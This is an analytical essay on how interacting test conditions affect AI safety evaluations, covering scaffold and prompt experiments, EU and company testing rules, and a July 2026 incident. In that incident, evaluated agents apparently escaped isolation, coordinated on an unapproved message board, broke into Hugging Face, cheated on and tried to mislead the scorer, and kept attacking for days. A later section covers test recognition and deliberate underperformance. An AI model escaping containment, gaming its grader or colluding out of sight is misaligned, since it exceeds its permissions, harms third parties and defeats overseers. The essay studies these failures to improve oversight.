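Map-reduce lowered scores partly because the copies of the model that worked on separate parts of a multiple-choice question seldom saw the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. A developer who uses this scaffold would still get the lower scores, but those scores don't necessarily mean that the model has become more biased or less truthful.

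Removing the answer options can change scores even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, five models gave non-sycophantic answers to the sycophancy questions 34% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53% in open-ended form. The difference was 33 percentage points for Opus and 3 for GPT-5.2, and the two formats ranked the models differently. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

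Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus in the data, the average loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6 but remains clear, and the small average effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

### Judging an action and taking it

A model that acts for a user has to apply what it knows about safety when it chooses its next step. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of situations, with the two situations in each pair differing in a single fact. In one pair, the model is about to upload a file, and company policy either permits or forbids the transfer. They presented each situation in three ways, asking the model to judge whether the action was safe, to choose between taking that exact action and stopping, or to choose freely what to do next.

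They measured sensitivity, which is how much the one fact changes the model's response. If a model blocks an action in 60% of unsafe cases and 5% of safe ones, its sensitivity is 55 percentage points. All six models were most sensitive when judging and least sensitive when choosing freely:

| Model | Judging safety | Take the action or stop | Choosing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73 | 68 | 42 |
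| MiniMax | 71 | 46 | 40 |
| GLM | 59 | 36 | 2 |
| Gemma | 55 | 28 | 20 |
| Mistral | 54 | 45 | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 53 | 41 | 11 |

GLM judged 59% of the unsafe actions to be unsafe, but took 98% of them when it could choose freely. It looks slightly safer than Mistral on judgement alone, but its choice of action hardly depended on the safety fact. The kind of fact also mattered. When the fact was an explicit rule, Qwen's sensitivity was still 80 points with a free choice, while DeepSeek's fell from 88 points when judging actions to 6 when choosing them.

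The free choice differs from the narrower one in both its wording and the actions on offer. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues tested each of two wordings with each of two sets of options. One wording presented the moment as a checkpoint where the model only had to make a decision, and the other let it continue its task. One set of options contained only the proposed action and stopping, and the other also allowed any alternative. The checkpoint wording raised sensitivity in every model, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. The effect of limiting the options varied in size and direction from model to model, and so did its interaction with the wording. A developer therefore can't predict free behaviour from a checkpoint result by applying the same correction to every model.

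The experiment recorded only the model's first response, before any tool ran, so it doesn't show whether a model would have corrected itself later. The checkpoint wording combined several cues, and any of them could have caused the effect. Two people checked 120 of the pairs, and both approved 105 on every criterion. Some flawed pairs may remain, though probably too few to explain gaps of 20 points or more.

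### Instructions that combine badly

Developers often write prompts that ask for a particular output format, give the model a role and stress how important the task is. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested these three factors together on 164 programming problems. Each factor had three levels:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Output format | Free, JSON or XML |
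| Role | None, developer, or senior Python developer with 15 years' experience |
| Urgency | None, a request for care, or an emergency that could cost someone their job |

Five OpenAI models attempted every problem under all 27 combinations, for a total of 22,140 runs, and were scored on the share of programs that passed every test. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, prompts with all three elements scored 3 to 12 points lower than expected from each element's separate effect. The largest shortfall was 12.2 points, or 20 problems, when GPT-4o-mini had to write JSON as an expert and take particular care. JSON produced larger shortfalls than XML. Both sizes of the newer GPT-4.1 largely avoided these shortfalls, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better with a structured format.

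These comparisons have several weaknesses. Each model answered each problem once per condition, so a 3-point difference is only five problems. Prompts with more instructions are also longer, and length alone might affect the results. Jadhav and colleagues had to run o3-mini with different settings from the others, which may partly explain its different pattern. They picked out the 12.2 points as the largest of 40 such estimates, eight for each model, and the largest of many noisy estimates usually exaggerates the true effect.

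### What each experiment counts as an interaction

The four experiments measure different things under the name of interaction, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

For a single question, we score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0 in the usual formula, Y(both) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither). A joint failure in M³-Test, where the model fails only when both changes are made, gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, a positive interaction. But if each change alone causes a failure, both together give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Wan and Wang's count of joint failures leaves out these negative cases, while an average over all the questions includes them.

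The average interaction in the data is almost exactly zero. Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.47% with no change and 69.38% with a single change, so one change lowered the score by 2.09 points on average. Doubling that loss predicts a score of 67.29% for joint changes, and the actual score was 67.28%. The same calculation is accurate to within 0.1 points for the other three models. An engineer who saw only the average scores would conclude that image and text changes do not interact. Yet when the changes were combined, the Qwen models failed more than a quarter of the questions they had passed under each change alone.

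Two changes can also cause a failure together that neither causes alone, even if their effects inside the model simply add up and neither makes the other more harmful. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer starts at 10 units and each change removes 6. Either change alone leaves a preference of 4, so the model still answers correctly, but both together leave −2, so it answers incorrectly.

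Gringras tests for interactions with a regression on the odds of a safe response, while the table of variance shares uses plain percentages. As the lung cancer data showed, an interaction can change sign when the scale changes. The sycophancy interaction is present on both scales because the effect is negative for one model and positive for another. In percentage points, the interaction is 18.8 − (−16.8) = 35.6. With about 500 questions per score, its standard error would be about 4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

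Chen and colleagues apply the standard formula to sensitivities, which are already differences between safe and unsafe cases. The 8 to 29 points they report for checkpoint wording are therefore an interaction between the wording and the safety fact. The interaction they describe as being between wording and options also includes the safety fact, so it involves three factors.

Jadhav and colleagues describe their measure as a three-way interaction. They calculate

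I = Y(all three) − Y(format) − Y(role) − Y(urgency) + 2 × Y(none)

The formula subtracts the three separate effects but not the interactions between pairs. Suppose JSON and an expert role together lower the score by 12 points beyond their separate effects, whatever the urgency. The formula gives −12, although urgency plays no part. A true three-way interaction also subtracts the three pairwise interactions, so here it would be zero. A developer can still use the formula to check whether separate tests predict the result of the full prompt, but not to find which instructions to keep apart.

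The significance tests compare pairs of conditions, such as a full prompt and a prompt with one element. A full prompt can perform significantly worse than a simpler one even if the effects of its elements just add up, so these tests do not establish that the elements interact.

### Running fewer of the combinations

A full experiment tests every combination of conditions, so the number of tests grows quickly. A prompt with seven optional components has 128 versions, and each needs enough questions to give a reliable score. A screening design is a small, balanced set of tests for finding the components that matter most. If none of the components interact, eight versions are enough to estimate the separate effect of each of the seven.

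If they do interact, the design can blame the wrong component. Suppose a model scores 80%, and no component has any effect except that a role and urgency together lower the score to 68%. A developer tests four of the eight possible prompts:

| Format | Role | Urgency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 80% |
| On | On | Off | 80% |
| On | Off | On | 80% |
| Off | On | On | 68% |

The two prompts with the format average 80% and the two without it average 74%, so the format seems to help by 6 points when it actually has no effect. Running the other four prompts would reveal the mistake. With seven components, the developer can separate the individual effects from the pairwise interactions by repeating the first eight versions with every component switched the other way. That takes 16 versions, compared with 128 for every combination. Estimating every pairwise interaction as well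 would take at least 29 versions.

Screening can also discard a component whose effects on different models cancel out. Map-reduce had large and opposite effects on Opus and Llama 4 but changed the average sycophancy score by less than half a point, so a developer screening for average effects across models would probably have dropped it.

Developers can also run fewer tests by predicting the untested combinations from the tested ones. For average accuracy in M³-Test, adding up the separate effects would have predicted the joint scores almost perfectly, with 41 conditions instead of 441. The same method predicts the sycophancy scores poorly. Map-reduce raised the non-sycophantic share by an average of 4.8 points across the four models other than Opus. Adding this to Opus's direct score predicts 53.8%, but the actual score was 32.2%. A developer who relies on predictions should hold back some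 tested combinations and check the predictions against them before trusting the rest.

Neither method is well suited to finding which questions fail. A question that fails under 7 of 400 conditions has only about a 36% chance of failing at least one of 25 random tests. The order learned from other models does much better, but it requires earlier results from those models. In Wan and Wang's experiment, collecting these from three other models took between 327,000 and 420,000 queries. Testing a new model on 300 questions then took 10,000 to 13,000 queries. The method therefore makes most sense for an organisation that tests many models on the same kinds of input and keeps the full results each time.

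## Frontier AI: which combinations developers and regulators require to be tested

In the experiments on prompts and scaffolds, models mostly answered short questions. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, can also use tools, work on one task for hours and run in many copies at once. Their developers have to decide which of these conditions to test together. The EU has the most detailed public requirements for that decision.

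### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers large-scale risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025.

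Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must evaluate the model with "state-of-the-art" elicitation, which means designing tests to bring out the full extent of what the model can do. The Code's examples of what to adjust include the computing power the model may use on a task, rate limits, the scaffold, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) and prompt wording. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could. They must also match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it the same tools as the planned product. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must separately test how well the safeguards withstand attack.

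These rules direct testers to two parts of the envelope, one near a corner, with good tools, plenty of computing power and few safeguards, and the other near normal use. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, which is the closest the Code comes to requiring particular combinations. The Code sets no minimum coverage and does not require companies to list the combinations they leave out. Safeguards and the six examples above make seven conditions, which have 128 combinations at two settings each. A company could plausibly comply after testing a handful of them.

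A corner test makes sense for measuring capability, because a model with better tools and more time can usually do more. It is less reliable for measuring how a model tends to behave. Gringras found that the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less so, so the worst setting for one model may not be the worst for another.

The Code lists interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk, but it does not specify how many agents to run at once or whether to allow network access. It does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which could reveal a dangerous combination that nobody had listed.

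The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation requirement with what eight developers report. Its examples include cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model could generate, and weapons-related tests that counted success within five attempts. Each example describes one condition. To know which combination a score represents, a reader also needs to know which tools, scaffold and safeguards were used.

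### Company frameworks and state laws

The companies' frameworks also favour testing the worst-case combination of conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for tests with the best available scaffolds, the strongest system settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy called for testing models without safety training and considering what an attacker could add through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts. Google DeepMind aims, under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, to give models suitable scaffolding during tests. None of the three frameworks specified how many combinations must be tested or what coverage the tests must achieve.

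California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the risks of using models internally as well as selling them. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Both laws let the developer choose the test conditions.

Under the Code, a signatory must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but earlier in development it can use lighter tests that do not have to follow the elicitation rules. A research model that the company never plans to put on the market may therefore go without a full assessment, however capable it is.

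### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including an internal research model that it did not intend to release. The models ran as agents, using tools to work through tasks step by step. Agents that should have been isolated reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nobody had directed them to do this, and they were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

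OpenAI brought in two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI had not set up or approved.

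Several conditions were present together:

| Condition | In the July tests | In the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | No production classifiers, system prompts or automatic review of actions | Test with few safeguards, and test the safeguards themselves |
| Tools and network | No direct internet access, but a shared service for installing software | Match tools to expected use; no setting for network access |
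| Length of work | Up to far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow | Adapt computing power and allow long runs |
| Difficulty | 198 of 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved | No requirement |
| Number of agents | About 1,200, meant to work separately | A possible source of risk, but no number to test |

The classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were off because OpenAI wanted to know what the models could do without them. But a test like this can be the most dangerous use of a model. Engine makers fire birds into an engine bolted down in a test cell, where debris can't reach the public. A developer that tests a model under a combination of extreme conditions similarly needs a test environment that can contain it.

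### What the evidence can and cannot separate

The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that difficulty mattered, but not that it was the only cause. OpenAI's technical report found that agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. Agents stuck on an impossible task have more reason to keep working, so the effects of difficulty and reasoning time are hard to separate without varying each independently.

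After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth of that in the research set-up when the model ran with the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to Codex, its coding tool, in another. Because OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

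Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of finding a way out in the research set-up and a 0.1% chance in the product set-up, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets out is:

| Set-up | One agent | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Product | 0.1% | 70% |

Testing single agents would make the product set-up look very safe. The last column is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance for one agent and N is the number of agents.

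A shared message board makes the number of agents matter more. In the product set-up, an average of about one of the 1,200 agents would get out if they could not communicate. If the first one could pass its discovery to all the others, the average share that gets out could rise from 0.1% to as much as 70%. A message board doesn't help a single agent, so the interaction between the number of agents and the message board would be 70 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1, or 69.9 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because some of the July agents refused to take part.

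No published comparison measures such an interaction in the real tests. Measuring it would require runs that vary the conditions separately, such as many agents without a shared channel and few agents with one. Five conditions with two settings each have 32 combinations. A balanced half, 16 combinations, could estimate every separate effect and every pairwise interaction if interactions among three or more conditions were negligible. Because agents share discoveries through the message board, each whole group of agents would count as one run, which makes the experiment more expensive.

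Another test in 2026 had the same limitation. The UK AI Security Institute made 122 runs with internet access on and classifiers off, and 10 of them (about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14%) produced a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. In the interaction formula, these runs measure only Y(both), the one term missing when each condition is tested separately. Without runs that changed only the internet access or only the classifiers, nobody can tell whether either condition alone would have been harmless.

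### Warnings before July

The agents had started leaving messages for one another in May, during training. Late that month, an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team repaired the affected service and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

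Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. The leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, so they treated the outage as a security fault in one service. Boeing and Rolls-Royce had similarly attributed odd results in icing tests to the test rigs. In both cases, the people running the tests fixed or explained the immediate problem without asking whether the same behaviour could return in another form.

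Training had also made the problem worse. OpenAI later found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some were rewarded for solving tasks this way, which reinforced the behaviour. A pre-release test alone would not have shown where the behaviour came from.

### What changed, and how binding it is

OpenAI's main response, announced on 26 August, requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning (chain of thought) in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra class, the requirement also covers all other tool use. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when staff saw an alert but let the run continue.

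OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its test environments and began training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It had paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. These measures mostly contain and detect bad behaviour, but they do not specify which combinations of agents, tools and safeguards the company has to test.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but catching a known failure is weaker evidence that a method will catch a new one, as with the combined tests of solar panel backsheets.

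OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and published the new rules 37 days later. After British Airways Flight 38, regulators took most of a year to issue the first airworthiness directive. But an airline that ignores a directive breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft, while OpenAI can relax the rules it wrote for itself.

State law can make such promises more binding. In California, a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a rule in that framework has more force than one in a blog post. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, require access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

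Two other requirements in the Code resemble aviation rules. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must also update its safety report when it has reason to think its earlier conclusion is no longer sound, for example after a serious incident involving "a similar model". The attack by OpenAI's agents could therefore oblige other companies to reassess their own models, much as an airworthiness directive covers other aircraft of the same design. Each company would decide for itself whether its model was similar enough.

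### The case for borrowing from certification

An AI test result needs to specify the conditions it covers, just as an aircraft's approval covers specified temperatures, speeds and weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that every audit finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and that it lapse automatically if one of those conditions changes. The Code's weaker version requires a company to describe foreseeable conditions that would undermine its safety argument.

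Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally. They warned in January 2026 that a model could cause harm even if it never reached customers, and the attack on Hugging Face six months later was a clear example.

A stated envelope is more useful if the developer also records what it left out and why. For instance, a developer might test single agents with and without internet access, but test groups of agents only without it, and record that it omitted groups with access because the network would block their access. If a group then got past the block, readers could see that the tests no longer covered the situation. The record would make it harder to treat the escape as a minor network fault, though it would not prevent the escape.

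AI safety benchmarks rarely include such a record. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks researchers had already identified and defined. Only 34% specified which risks they did not cover. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which doesn't measure how bad a failure would be.

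They suggest weighting failures by how often each kind of request occurs, which resembles the way building codes allow for the likelihood of loads. Their formula is

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Applied to their figures for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, it gives:

| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 |
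|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last two results differ from the figures Yu and colleagues give, about 1,150 and 120, which do not follow from their formula. They are still right that similar refusal rates can go with very different numbers of harmful answers. But a model that does not refuse a request does not always give a harmful answer, and one answer about a weapon could matter more than thousands about something else.

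Certification also relies on independent investigators. The NTSB can investigate an air accident whether or not the airline agrees, whereas METR and Redwood Research worked on terms agreed with OpenAI. beSpacific's copy of their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that three people spent six days at OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation was valuable, but most of the earlier warnings and the training that shaped the behaviour fell outside its main period.

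The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally through independent researchers. The investigators would ask what drove a model's behaviour and how its training and use produced that drive. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so there would be enough cases to look for recurring combinations.

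Safety engineers also object to how AI companies use safety cases, the kind of argument that the new UN rules for automated driving rely on too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to release a model, whereas in established industries the argument starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They point out that bird tests are one step in showing that an engine is safe, and that engineers also rely on the decisions made throughout its development.

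The July attack supports them, because much of the relevant evidence came from training. Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, had earlier criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds and argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A published list of tested and omitted combinations would at least let outsiders check whether the evidence fits the argument.

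### No physical theory to fill the gaps

Engineers can often calculate what happens between tested conditions, as NASA did for the lunar module's landings. No theory lets developers do the same for a language model given a new tool, a longer task and a thousand other agents at once. If developers can't predict behavior between tested conditions, a stated envelope may give the false impression that everything inside it is safe.

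Defenders of the comparison can reply that certification has often worked without a good theory. Ice built up apparently at random in Boeing's test pipes, and the bird rules drew heavily on accident records. Developers can likewise measure a trend, such as the rise in message board use with longer reasoning, and test whether it continues at points they held back.

This answers part of the objection. A measured trend can help within the tested range, but it is weak evidence about a model that works ten times longer. Margins have the same problem. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for incomplete elicitation, changes in capability and failed safeguards, but it gives no unit for measuring that margin. NASA could measure its margin in extra missions. Developers should therefore claim a smaller envelope than an engineer who can rely on well-understood physics would, and enforce its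 limits with technical controls.

### Models that keep changing

An airliner can keep the same engines for decades, but a developer may change a model, its tools or the software around it every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days. The Code suggests at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most kinds of evaluation, so a company that made a significant change every month would have to evaluate almost continuously.

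The usual reply is to match the retest to the change. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automatic checks for things that change quickly, reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance. The Code already requires a company to update its assessment before it releases a deliberate change, such as added tools or computing power, that undermines the earlier safety argument. The company can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply.

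Deciding which parts still apply is difficult if conditions interact. The Code lets a company reduce its testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. Wan and Wang's comparison of two Qwen models is a reason to be cautious about such similarity arguments. Repeating a short set of combined tests after every change would be a better check than average scores alone.

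### Users who search for weak combinations

Building codes can treat a heavy snowfall and a gale as an unlikely pair because the weather does not depend on a building's weaknesses. Some users of AI models, however, search for combinations that defeat the safeguards. If one prompt in 10,000 works, a single random attempt will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Once someone publishes a prompt that works, others can use it on the first try. Past use is then a poor guide to how often a combination will occur next month.

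Here certification can borrow from security testing, in which testers assume an attacker. The Code requires testers to match the skills of relevant attackers and to test safeguards under attack. Developers can also design the system so that one failure is not enough to cause harm, for example by separately checking the request, the model's actions and its network access. IEEE 1848 takes this approach to electromagnetic disturbances.

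Separate checks help only if the same trick does not defeat them all. If three checks each fail one time in 100 and are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts, but if one kind of input defeats all three, they may fail together almost as often as a single check does. Developers can't distinguish these cases by testing each check on its own, so they have to attack the whole system with every check running.

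In the July attack, the agents themselves searched for weak combinations and shared what they found. Ordinary security testing may miss this case, because a developer that assumes only malicious users will look for such combinations would not test for it.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a steel beam, an AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested and respond differently. The Code includes this behaviour in its definition of deception and requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.

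Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves unsafely in a share u of all other cases. Testers will observe a rate of

(1 − r) × u

If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves safely in those, but is unsafe in 5% of other cases, the observed rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind makes the 0.5% estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Whether a case looks like a test is in effect another condition, and the tests mostly cover one of its values. Takata's tests had a similar gap in their coverage of damp inflators.

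Knowing that they are being tested can also make agents behave worse. In July, agents studied public material about the hacking test and came to believe that its scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, but the version OpenAI used did not check for this. Because of this mistake, many agents that already had the answers they needed kept working on the attack for days. They also tried to mislead the automatic scorer, although OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

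Regulators have dealt with products that detect when they are being tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. The EU now also measures emissions on real roads. AI developers can do the same by testing models on tasks that look like real work and monitoring them in use.

The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, so investigators could find it in the code, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Reading the model's reasoning can help, as it did in the July investigation, but only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Developers can also vary how realistic the tests are while keeping the task the same. If unsafe behaviour becomes more common as the tests become more realistic, they should expect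 a higher rate in use than in testing.
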